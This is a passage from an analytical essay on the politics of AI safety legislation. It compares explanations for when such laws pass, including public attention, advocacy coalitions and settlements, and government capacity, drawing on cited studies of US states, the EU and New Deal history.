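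Quiet politics can help other groups too. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, cites research on powerful Danish unions that do well in negotiations away from public view. AI safety advocates had some of their early successes this way. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted experts to explain it. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly before his government founded its AI institute and held an international safety summit. However, the advocates obtained research and voluntary commitments, not binding duties, which cost companies more and give them a stronger reason to resist.

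Companies can also win when the public is watching. Culpepper describes Swiss referendums in which united business groups lost on immigration and executive pay but defeated an inheritance tax, after persuading the press that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. AI companies make a similar argument about startups. Public attention may therefore remove the advantage companies get from obscurity, but they can still use arguments that voters find convincing. Culpepper adds that public attention constrains politicians less when people no longer share the same news.

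A loud dispute among people who work on AI does not necessarily mean that voters are paying attention. The fight over California's SB 1047 was highly politicised, and the governor still vetoed the bill. The veto counts against the theory only if ordinary Californians were also following the fight.

### Windows and thresholds

Public attention has to arrive when legislators have a proposal ready to pass. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that usually run separately. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to believe need action. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have developed, and the politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. A large change becomes possible in a short "policy window" when the three meet. For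 an AI law, a serious incident might supply the problem, a drafted bill the policy, and a newly elected governor the politics.

If each of the three streams is favourable 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be favourable at once only 0.8% of the time. If campaigners always have a workable bill ready, the figure rises to 4%. In practice, the streams affect one another, since an incident can change the public mood as well as reveal a problem, but the example shows why people spend years refining bills that have no immediate prospect of passing.

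Kingdon's account deals mostly with timing. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy changes tend to be either very small or very large. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they observe that American policies often stay nearly the same for years and then change dramatically. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology, and note that Congress did not create Medicare in 1965 through a series of small adjustments.

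In quiet periods, a small group of officials, companies and experts handles an issue and broadly agrees on what the problem is. Legislators have limited time, so they ignore moderate complaints, and rules that require several bodies to agree make change harder still. Pressure therefore produces almost no change until it passes some threshold. After that, the process can reinforce itself, as attention from one committee or newspaper encourages others to look and legislators who ignored the issue start competing to act on it.

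### How to tell building pressure from ignored pressure

The threshold makes this theory hard to refute, because supporters can say that public pressure crossed it if a law passes and that pressure is still building if none does.

Suppose a legislature acts only when public pressure reaches 10 units. Two campaigns each add 2 units a year, but as people lose interest, the first loses a tenth of its accumulated pressure each year and the second loses three tenths. After three years they stand at 5.4 and 4.4. The first passes the threshold in its seventh year, while the second never gets above 6.7, however long it continues. Neither changes the law in the first six years, so no one could tell them apart during that time by looking only at enacted laws.

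Before any law passes, researchers have to look for other signs of whether public pressure is building or legislators are ignoring it. If pressure is building, more voters should name AI as a priority each year, and the number should stay above its earlier level after a news story ends. Successive bills should get further, for example from a committee hearing to a floor vote. Officials who avoided the subject should start to take positions, and opponents should offer concessions they previously refused. If legislators are ignoring the pressure, polls may still show high support, but similar bills will fail at the same stage year after year.

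Opponents' spending is harder to interpret, because a company may spend more when it fears losing or when it has found a method that works. A fair test would also set the measures and a deadline in advance. If AI remained among voters' main concerns for two full legislative sessions and a workable bill still died in the same committee, the view that public attention can overcome organised opposition would have failed in that case.

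### Support, salience and votes

A person can tell a pollster they support regulation without following the issue or choosing a candidate because of it. Campaigners often treat such support as evidence that people do both. Gupta (2015), in *Anthony Downs, “Up and Down with Ecology”*, makes a related distinction between holding an opinion and paying attention.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 voters favour an AI safety bill and 200 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over the bill, a legislator who backs it gains 8 votes and loses 20, so she has good electoral reasons to oppose it even though four fifths of her voters want it.

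Support for a policy and willingness to act on it can move in different directions. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents were pessimistic about what AI would do to jobs, and many wanted government intervention. After seeing competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation, they could sign real petitions on Change.org. The narratives shifted their policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take part in political action. Signing a petition is a weak proxy for voting, and messages about children or catastrophic accidents might work differently. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a message that changes opinions will also mobilise people.

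The policy writer Anton Leicht has made the best-known argument that public support for AI safety lacks political force. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), he accepted that safety rules poll well but noted that safety was "nowhere to be seen" when people ranked their priorities. Opponents could connect their position to economic growth, cutting bureaucracy and American power, which many voters ranked highly.

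He thought safety advocates also lacked two other sources of leverage. Neither party had made AI safety part of its platform. Republicans associated it with Democrats, and Democrats did not care enough to pass safety legislation when they won. Advocates also could not rely on "Secret Congress", a nickname for bipartisan deals on issues that few voters notice, because such deals have to be cheap. If a policy is costly, one party can gain by attacking it in public.

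Critics reply that low public attention to AI is a reason to campaign. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, said that the public already favoured a pause and that his group's job was to turn that support into action. Transformer also pointed out that successes won by insiders had proved fragile. For example, President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) agrees that campaigners need to mobilise the public but argues that warnings about extinction are unlikely to do so. It cites films such as *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, as examples of how an issue can gain public attention.

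Some campaigners offer their own results as evidence for this view. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reported that the advocacy group ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 had supported its campaign for binding regulation. This is good evidence that direct warnings don't necessarily repel politicians. But endorsing a campaign is much less politically risky for a lawmaker than voting for a bill against the wishes of party leaders.

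In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht replies that a deliberately built movement could waste the support that already exists. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht attributes much of that result to public opposition, which he thinks influenced senators because they believed it was spontaneous. If well-funded safety groups had organised the opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as artificial. He also expects a mass movement to drift towards other grievances about technology companies, and to keep making simple demands after the technology has made them obsolete.

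The moratorium vote is weaker evidence for the attention view than it appears, because the moratorium's opponents were defending the status quo, which is easier than changing it. Leicht's later essay *Seductive Salience* argues that public anger works well for blocking proposals because people need to agree only on what they dislike, while writing a law requires them to agree on its contents. Leicht expects AI to become a major political issue, but thinks policy will then depend more on the economy and the general public mood than on the merits of each proposal. If he is right, advocates could get the attention they wanted and still end up with a law that does little for safety.

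### When attention fades

Public interest may also disappear too soon. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that most major domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle". A problem exists for some time before the public notices it. People then become alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, until they realise what a solution would cost. Some get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem because it frightens them, and others get bored. Public interest shifts to another issue while the problem remains largely unsolved.

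This is a serious objection for AI laws because legislatures are slow. If attention lasts six months and a bill takes a year to draft and pass, opponents can win by waiting. Even the British campaign against the slave trade, which one PauseAI organiser cited to Transformer as a hopeful precedent, took twenty years from the founding of its main committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807.

One reply is that campaigners can do most of the work before the public starts paying attention. If legislators already have a text and need only four months to pass it, six months of attention is enough. Despite his doubts about movements, Leicht also recommends developing proposals before politicians start looking for them. But AI bills go out of date, as Ball's objection to fixed computing thresholds implies.

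Another reply is that a short burst of attention can create organisations that outlast it. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, including new, replaced and abolished agencies. These changes peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In fields where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards, so government involvement did not return to its old level when attention faded.

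These numbers include the abolition of agencies as well as their creation, but Peters and Hogwood found that the creation of new agencies also tended to be higher after a peak, which supports their case. The larger problem is that they studied only fields in which the government had acted. Their data would omit a public alarm that faded without producing any organisation, so the study shows that a window can have lasting effects but not how often campaigners miss one.

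### What this view predicts

If public attention has an effect of its own, the same bill should do better when more voters care about it, even if its opponents spend as much and the same people can veto it. The organised-opposition view gives no reason to expect this. It also suggests that a law that passes will usually be a small step, whereas punctuated equilibrium implies long inaction followed by a large change.

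If public attention causes laws to pass, concessions should follow a rise in attention. On a third view, laws pass when the opposing coalition splits or the two sides settle, which could happen without any public attention. A fourth view emphasises the staff, money and expertise of governments. These usually change slowly, so they would not easily explain why a legislature passed a bill it had rejected a year earlier.

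The attention view also implies that, within a single law, companies should do best on the clauses few voters notice, such as definitions, penalties and effective dates, and worst on the duties a newspaper can explain in a headline.

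## The view that laws pass when coalitions split or settle

The third view explains new laws by changes in the coalitions. In the earlier example, a law at 7 failed because the committee chair preferred 3. Suppose the chair preferred 3 because every business group in the district opposed strict rules. The coalition would split if local insurers decided they wanted developers to test their models. The chair would then hear two business positions instead of one, and might accept 7. In a settlement, the groups on both sides might agree on a law at 4, which the chair could already accept.

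### The Advocacy Coalition Framework

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the Advocacy Coalition Framework in the 1980s to explain long disputes over technical subjects, at first mostly American energy and environmental policy. They study a "policy subsystem", the people who regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one place, such as water in California. These include researchers, journalists and some judges as well as legislators, officials and lobbyists. A subsystem usually contains two to five coalitions, each held together by important shared beliefs.

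In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible sort these beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about matters such as liberty, equality and the proper role of government. They mostly form in childhood and rarely change. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole subsystem. In AI policy, they would include how serious the risks are and whether governments or companies should set the rules. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as whether a developer should have 3 days or 15 to report an incident, and are the easiest to change. Around Lake Tahoe, people who disagreed about whether to develop the land or preserve it might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes with severe erosion.

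A person's deep core beliefs do not determine their policy core beliefs. Sabatier and Weible note that some conservatives who generally prefer markets support much more government intervention against water pollution. Similarly, a Republican who distrusts regulation can support strict rules on chatbots for children.

Coalitions find it hard to settle because people see their opponents as more powerful, more malicious and less trustworthy than they probably are, which Sabatier and Weible call the "devil shift". People also remember defeats better than victories. The devil shift may partly answer Olson's puzzle about why anyone joins a campaign when they could leave the work to others. Members who exaggerate the threat also exaggerate the benefit of fighting it, and cooperating with people who already agree with them takes little effort. As of 2007, no empirical study had tested these explanations.

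Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected allies and opponents to stay much the same for a decade or so. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) reports that some studies found stable membership and others found defections. AI coalitions have changed faster than that, perhaps because the subject is new and many organisations have not yet settled on a position. If so, splits should become rarer as the field matures.

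Companies may also be easier to detach from a coalition than campaigners are. A study of offshore oil leasing, which Sabatier and Weible cite, found that self-interest mattered more to economic groups than to ideological ones. A bill's sponsor can exempt small firms and perhaps end their opposition, but no exemption will satisfy a group that thinks the government should not regulate AI at all.

### Four paths to a major change

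Sabatier and Weible list four ways policy can change substantially. One is a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government. The Iranian revolution of 1979, for example, affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. Another is a shock from inside, such as the Santa Barbara oil spill, a failure within the petroleum field. Either kind can bring attention and money to the losing side, but an inside shock can also make the dominant coalition doubt its own policies. A serious accident involving a frontier model would probably do this in AI policy, while a recession would not.

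Learning is a slower path that can take ten years or more and mostly changes secondary beliefs. Weible and Nohrstedt expect opponents to learn most from each other when conflict is moderate, because they attend to other issues when it is mild and concentrate on defending their positions when it is severe. Policy brokers, who mainly want to contain the conflict and find a reasonable solution, may learn first and then help the coalitions learn. The evidence on learning between coalitions is again mixed.

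The last path is a negotiated agreement, which Sabatier and Weible added because coalitions that had fought for decades, as at Lake Tahoe, sometimes agreed to large changes without a shock. This path most clearly distinguishes the third view from the view about public attention, since shocks often work by attracting attention.

Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, catalogued 161 applications of the framework from 2007 to 2014, and an earlier review covered 80 more. But according to Nohrstedt and Weible, most studies of policy change describe a single case and confirm one or more of the four paths. Researchers usually begin with a policy that changed and look for the cause, so they omit the shocks that changed nothing and the negotiations that collapsed. A count of these studies would therefore be a poor measure of how often a shock or a negotiation leads to a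 law. The four paths are also so broad that almost any change will fit at least one.

### When opponents reach an agreement

Sabatier and Weible combined the framework with research on mediation to produce nine conditions that make a negotiated agreement more likely:

1. Every side finds the present situation unacceptable, which mediators call a "hurting stalemate".
2. All the relevant groups take part, including the difficult ones.
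3. A skilled and neutral person leads the talks.
4. Decisions require consensus.
5. Money for the talks comes from more than one coalition.
6. The same representatives meet at least half a dozen times over a year or so, and report regularly to the groups they represent.
7. Much of the dispute concerns facts that research could help to resolve.
8. The participants come to trust one another to listen and to keep promises.
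9. The participants have few attractive alternatives to an agreement, such as a friendlier court or agency.

A settlement comes only after a stalemate that hurts both sides, as in the war of attrition that Alesina and Drazen described. A group that is satisfied with the status quo has no reason to concede anything. Suppose the current law has a strictness of 2, and each additional point would cost AI companies $50 million a year. If the companies lose nothing by waiting, they will reject anything above 2. If conflicting state laws begin to cost them $150 million a year, they would accept a national law as strict as 5 to replace those laws. Safety groups that would settle for 4 could then make a deal. But if strong state laws already protected the public well, the safety groups might refuse to give them up for anything below 6, and no deal would be possible.

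The consensus rule seems at odds with Tsebelis's theory, since it gives every group at the table a veto. Sabatier and Weible reason that dissatisfied groups can already wreck an agreement afterwards by appealing to a court, an agency or another level of government, so it is better to learn their objections while the text can still change.

American AI policy probably meets few of these conditions. Each side has several alternatives to a settlement. Companies that lose in a state legislature can turn to the governor, the courts or Congress, and safety groups that lose in Congress can return to the states. Two legislators can still write a compromise, as Obernolte and Trahan did, but groups that took no part in the negotiations have not agreed to it and can still fight it. The factual condition is more promising. Researchers can help establish how much a safety test costs or which companies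 a computing threshold would cover, but not whether a society should accept a small risk of catastrophe in return for faster growth.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Opponents of a rule can also lose because some of them gain from it. Bruce Yandle called such alliances, like the one behind the scrubber law, "Baptists and bootleggers". The two groups need not like each other or even meet. The Baptists give legislators a respectable moral argument for banning Sunday alcohol sales. The bootleggers, who gain a day without legal competitors, can support friendly politicians without speaking in public.

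In AI policy, a large developer that already tests its models would lose little from a law requiring such tests, and would gain if the law imposed new costs on its rivals. Its support would divide the industry and make it harder for legislators to dismiss the bill as hostile to business. But moral campaigners may accept any version that requires testing, while the developer has a strong reason to seek the version that costs its smaller rivals the most. A company's support for a bill therefore helps campaigners but is poor evidence that the bill is well designed.

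Sincere campaigners can also want the same measure for different reasons. Some researchers worry about present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, while others worry about much more powerful future systems. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the two groups cooperate through what constitutional lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling why. They think this is appropriate when the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one achievement of this approach.

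They also draw on the history of other technologies. Scientists and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals, built links with Soviet scientists and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. But nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and may have lost a chance to influence policy as a result. These cases make the proposal plausible, but they do not isolate the effect of unity, since the treaty also needed two governments that wanted to sign it.

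The proposal is mainly a way to hold together people who already favour responsible AI policy, and it does less to win over a company that opposes regulation. It also works best while a measure remains general. Both groups of researchers could support independent audits, for example, but a bill would have to specify what the auditors look for, and a test for racial bias is very different from a test for dangerous capabilities.

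### Party conflict in early state AI laws

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how such agreements formed and weakened in American states. They combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws enacted between 2019 and 2022.

The survey went by email to 7,355 legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices responded, about 2%, although they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The respondents mostly agreed on general aims. 65% preferred to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address.

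The parties differed more on how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% preferred to let industry regulate itself. Republicans also thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies. The parties disagreed sharply about particular uses too. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

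The survey's large differences between the parties are more informative than the apparent agreement, because a sample of only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans could easily have missed a real gap of 10 or 15 percentage points. Legislators who answer an email about AI policy may also be unusually interested in regulating it.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four choices that can divide legislators by party: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the bill enters.

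A 2019 Idaho law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial shows how the way a problem is defined can affect a bill's passage. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Some legislators disputed the bias, and a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers called the bill "a solution in search of a problem". The Republican sponsor then emphasised that defendants could not see how the software weighed each factor. After the bill narrowly passed its committee, legislators removed the bias requirement but kept public access to the software's documents and data. Both chambers then passed the bill unanimously.

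The Idaho bill also had an effective bootlegger, the American Bail Coalition, which is the trade association of companies that insure bail. Risk assessment software threatens these companies because courts can use it to release defendants without requiring bail. The association helped draft and amend the bill, and its director testified in support. Established industries that AI might disrupt can therefore be useful allies for supporters of regulation, especially when AI developers have not yet organised their own lobbying.

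Changing the policy tool can weaken agreement, as in Illinois. In 2019 its legislators, with support from both parties, required companies to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. In 2021 they required employers that relied only on AI to select people for in-person interviews to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The 2021 requirement had no fee or enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

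Two Colorado bills drew different supporters and opponents. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed or sought major changes to a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, no academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill that paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Only a security trade association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI testified against it. Organisations that used the technology were divided or absent, and some Republicans voted for the bill.

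The facial recognition bill also illustrates what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping", in which supporters place a new issue in the existing policy field with the best political conditions. A bill about police alone would have entered a familiar dispute over crime, but this one also covered schools. In Idaho, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped turn the debate from criminal justice to the government's use of AI by describing a lawsuit over software that informed the state's Medicaid decisions. The hearings are better evidence of how each debate developed than of what the sponsors intended, since Colorado's sponsors may simply have been worried about schools.

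All four laws passed, so comparing them cannot show why some bills pass and others fail. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They chose the four from five enacted laws that regulated AI, because enacted bills leave fuller records of hearings and votes. Sympathetic academics and divided industries may have been just as common among bills that died in committee. A split or settlement is also not always necessary for a law to pass. Democrats had enough votes to pass the Colorado insurance law without winning over Republicans or the industry.

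Research on federal policy has the opposite limitation. Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author applied the framework to AI policy under President Biden and identified two coalitions, the "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and the "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. They concluded that the innovation coalition had influenced policy towards limited regulation. This is plausible, but Congress would probably have passed few binding rules even without effective lobbying, given the filibuster and the usual failure rate of bills. When a study covers a period with little binding regulation, it is hard to distinguish a coalition's influence from the difficulty of passing any law.

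Later disputes also involved more than two sides. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside Conservative Coalitions Battling AI Policy* (2026) described several conservative coalitions competing to influence AI policy. Former White House strategist Steve Bannon considered the dispute one of the most intense facing the Trump administration.

Researchers could test the third view by following bills from the start, as in the study of lobbying proposed earlier, and recording when each major opponent changed its position. If the view is right, bills should pass more often after a defection or settlement, even when public attention stays the same. But a defection that comes before a bill passes may not have caused it to pass, because a company that expects to lose may drop its opposition to get a seat in the negotiations.

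### Whether a settlement empties the law

Critics of compromise argue that supporters often get a law passed by removing the parts that would have made it work. During the Illinois debates, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notifying job applicants might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. Jacobson and colleagues describe a possible "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a light duty to prevent a heavier one and Democrats accept it because they cannot get more. A weak law may also let legislators say they have dealt with the problem.

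Supporters of compromise reply that a weak law can be a first step because it gives officials experience and information, and because companies that have adapted to it have less to fear from the next one. An Illinois representative described the 2021 reporting duty as "dipping our toe in the water". Illinois did strengthen its rules within two years, which counts against the claim that a weak law necessarily ends the effort. But the addition was small, and it received less Republican support than the original. California's change from SB 1047 to the narrower SB 53 also raises the question of whether a weak law leads to stronger ones.

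Whether a compromise benefits supporters of a strong law depends on how the weak law affects the timing of the strong one. Suppose the strong law would provide 10 units of protection a year and the weak one 2, and that without a compromise the strong law would pass in five years. The weak law provides 10 units over those five years. Each year it delays the strong law loses 8 units, so a delay of more than 15 months makes the compromise a net loss. If the weak law brings the strong one forward, supporters gain both the interim protection and the earlier strong law. If the strong law would never have passed, 2 units a year is an improvement, provided that the weak law does not make people less safe.

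To test the two arguments, researchers could compare states that enacted a weakened AI bill with states where a similar bill failed. Over about ten years, they would record the duties and penalties in force, any repeals, and how often officials enforced the rules. The results would favour the first-step argument if the states with weak laws reached strong duties sooner, and the critics if they reached them later. However, a simple comparison would be biased, because a state that passes even a weak law is probably friendlier to regulation from the start. Comparing only states where the bill passed or failed by a few votes would be fairer, since those states should be more alike.

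## The view that government capacity decides, tested across states and countries

Compromise can weaken a law before it passes, and even a strict law can achieve little if nobody can enforce it. The fourth view holds that legislatures enact AI rules, and keep them in force, where the state has the people, money, information and technical means to do so.

Suppose the committee chair in the earlier example would gladly accept a law at 7, but nobody on her staff can tell whether the bill's computing threshold would cover three companies or three hundred. She might leave the bill in committee until someone finds out, or borrow a definition from a company's lawyer. Either way, the public gets less regulation than she wanted, even though no opponent has used a veto.

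### Three kinds of capacity

Drafting capacity is the time and expertise that legislators and their staff can put into a bill. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that detailed rules need more of it than general ones, because the people who write them must know more about the industry. It cites a 2025 finding that the American federal government was severely short of staff with AI expertise, partly because agencies could not pay enough to recruit and keep them. Officials can get expertise from companies, but the advice also reflects the companies' interests.

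Officials can also get evidence from sources other than companies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments that American federal agencies received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. An agency that reads these comments therefore doesn't depend on companies for published research. It still depends on them for facts that only a developer has, such as how a model behaved in internal tests, and counting citations cannot measure that dependence.

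Enforcement capacity is the people, money and information an agency needs to enforce a law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates it on a scale that runs from no mention of resources to guaranteed long-term funding, required expertise and plans to recruit and keep staff. Participants in a Nigerian study, *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), said agencies often did not apply legal provisions on AI because they lacked the knowledge, resources or will. A lack of will is a political problem rather than a capacity problem, but it is hard to tell from outside which one is preventing enforcement.

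Rich governments have similar trouble. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which covers systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, describes a shortage of people who understand such systems in both the European Commission's AI Office and member states' authorities. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws around the world, warns against treating formal powers as a sign of enforcement capacity. After opening proceedings against the social network X, the Commission took almost two years to reach its first finding of non-compliance under the EU's law on online platforms.

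The technical means are the audits, tests and standards a law relies on. A legislature can require hiring software to be accurate, but someone must then decide how to measure accuracy and who will measure it. Legislators may leave a duty out of a bill because these methods are immature, but that is not always the real reason. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York dropped proposals to require frontier developers to hire outside evaluators, while legislators in Illinois kept that requirement. All three states could use the same young auditing industry, so its immaturity can't fully explain the difference.

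Weak enforcement can cancel out a strict penalty. Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a company would save €2 million by ignoring the ban and would be fined €35 million if caught. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, its expected fine is €3.5 million, so it would save money by complying. If they have the staff to catch only one in fifty, the expected fine falls to €700,000, which is less than the company would save by breaking the law.

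### Farms and factories in the New Deal

*State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal* (Skocpol and Finegold, 1982), the classic study of capacity, examines why President Franklin Roosevelt's farm programme became established during the Great Depression while his industrial programme collapsed. Congress passed the laws behind both programmes in the spring of 1933, and both laws gave the executive very broad powers. The Agricultural Adjustment Act aimed to raise farm prices. The National Industrial Recovery Act let each industry write a code to regulate production, with minimum wages, maximum hours and a right for workers to organise.

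The National Recovery Administration, which ran the industrial programme, had to assemble a staff from nothing and eventually employed more than 3,000 people. Within months it had made substantial progress toward more than 500 codes covering about 96% of American industry. It moved this quickly by relying on business. Most of its senior negotiators came from companies, sometimes from the industry whose code they were negotiating. The government knew little more about how industries worked than it had during the First World War, so companies supplied the information, and their trade associations usually ran the codes. At first, workers had representatives on fewer than 10% of the bodies that administered the codes, and consumers on 2%.

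Businesses had obtained nearly everything they asked for, but they came to regret the programme. Codes overlapped, so one firm could receive conflicting orders. Large firms fought small ones and chain stores fought independent shops, and the agency lacked the knowledge and independence to settle their disputes. The Supreme Court struck the programme down in May 1935, and Congress did not replace it.

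Roosevelt gave the farm programme an even less promising start. The man he chose to run it wanted to fix prices and sell surpluses abroad, but reported to a secretary of agriculture who wanted farmers to grow less. Each camp had its own division, with duplicate sections for wheat, cotton, and corn and hogs. But the programme was part of the Department of Agriculture, which had collected statistics on crops and livestock for decades. Officials needed those figures to work out how much each farmer normally produced and how much to pay him for producing less. The department also had ties to agricultural advisers across the country, who organised local committees of farmers. After some months of quarrels, the advocate of price fixing lost his post and his successor merged the two divisions.

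The farmers did better than the industrialists, which counts against the view that the best organised interests prevail. Industrialists were united and had strong associations, while farmers' organisations disagreed about what they wanted, and their leaders had to be coaxed into supporting production controls.

Skocpol and Finegold argue that farming was about as hard to regulate as industry, since a few large firms should be easier to coordinate than millions of family farms. But the government paid farmers to cooperate and offered companies no equivalent payment for following a code, and the comparison does not account for this difference. Even a badly staffed agency can find willing partners if it hands out money, although it would still need to know whom to pay and how much.

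Congress passed both laws even though the government had no industrial civil service. Capacity mattered more after the Court struck down the farm law as well. The department's planners had new proposals ready, farmers wanted the payments to continue, and Congress passed substitutes in 1936 and 1938. A competent agency may therefore help a law survive by satisfying its beneficiaries and having text ready for the next bill.

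North Carolina offers a small modern parallel. *Between Niti and Nyaya* reports that inventories of the state's AI systems came before any means for citizens to complain about them. An existing office can compile an inventory as part of its routine reporting, while a complaint process with real authority needs new staff and legal standing. One participant said officials had paced some commitments to match the available capacity. But the order of events fits the veto player theory just as well, because the governor's administration could order an inventory by itself, whereas public enforcement needed the legislature, where two bills with enforcement provisions remain in committee.

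### Money and party in the American states

In the Brookings Institution study *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tried to separate states that cannot act from states that do not want to. They used 385 AI bills and five facts about each state: the age of its population, income per person, success in reducing poverty, the governor's party and its voters' political leaning.

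The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions shared by states with many bills and combinations shared by states with few. The method does not estimate the average effect of income or party. Two combinations were associated with many bills: a younger population with Democratic-leaning voters, and high income with a Democratic governor. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both. Three combinations were associated with few bills: Republican-leaning voters, an older and poorer population, and an older population with a Republican governor.

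Denford and colleagues infer two barriers to regulation from these patterns. A material barrier stops states that lack money and administrative capacity, even where politicians recognise the risks. An ideological barrier stops states that could act but whose leaders distrust regulation. The contrast is clearest for bills on transparency, including those on deepfakes and chatbots. Rhode Island, Hawaii and New Mexico, which had lower incomes and Democratic governors, introduced few of these bills. So did New Hampshire and Wyoming, which had higher incomes and Republican governors.

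The evidence for the material barrier is weaker than the evidence for the ideological one. Income per person is a poor proxy for capacity, since a rich state can have a part-time legislature with hardly any staff. The analysis also sorts only 50 states into 32 possible combinations of five two-valued conditions, so reclassifying one or two states can change a result. Virginia had a Republican governor throughout the period and is listed that way in the results for transparency bills, but the results for governance bills list it among the states with a Democratic governor.

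The larger limitation is that the study mostly measures bills introduced. Its "high-performing" states are those where legislators proposed many bills, and introducing a bill takes little effort. If one state introduces 60 bills and passes five while another introduces 15 and passes five, the first looks four times as active although both pass the same number of laws. New York and Texas differed in roughly this way in 2025, when New York considered far more bills in the main AI areas but Texas enacted a much larger share of its bills. The two barriers may help explain where AI bills come from, but they are only indirect evidence about which ones become law.

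Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, found 181 AI bills in state legislatures from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They then estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year varied with its economy, politics and legislature.

This test gave little support to the view that capacity decides. The model included legislative professionalism, an index of legislators' pay, session length and staff size, which measures drafting capacity much more closely than income does. The index had no statistically clear relationship with adoption, and neither did income per person or the share of adults with a degree. But with so few laws, the estimates are very imprecise, and the test could have missed even a large effect of professional staff. States with larger economies adopted laws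 somewhat more often, which may reflect either greater resources or the presence of AI companies.

Party control predicted adoption only a little better. The tables of Parinandi and colleagues imply that the odds of adoption were six to nine times higher where Democrats controlled the whole state government, but the margin of error runs from no effect to more than a thirtyfold increase, and the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The governor's party and the average ideology of the legislature had no clear effect. Unified Democratic government was also unrelated to the number of bills introduced, although states that voted more heavily for Donald Trump introduced fewer. Votes on AI bills grew more partisan over the period, so the stronger party pattern that Denford and colleagues found for later bills may be a real change.

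A footnote gives some evidence for the veto player theory. The researchers had to drop a variable for whether one party held both chambers because it predicted adoption perfectly. Presumably no state with split chambers adopted a law. This evidence is weak because few states have split chambers.

The most consistent associations were with unemployment and inflation, and higher rates of each went with fewer AI laws. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. Reduced legislative capacity is another possible explanation, because unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic led many legislatures to shorten or suspend their sessions, leaving less time for new subjects. Inflation is even weaker evidence, because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year.

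### The European Union's delayed duties

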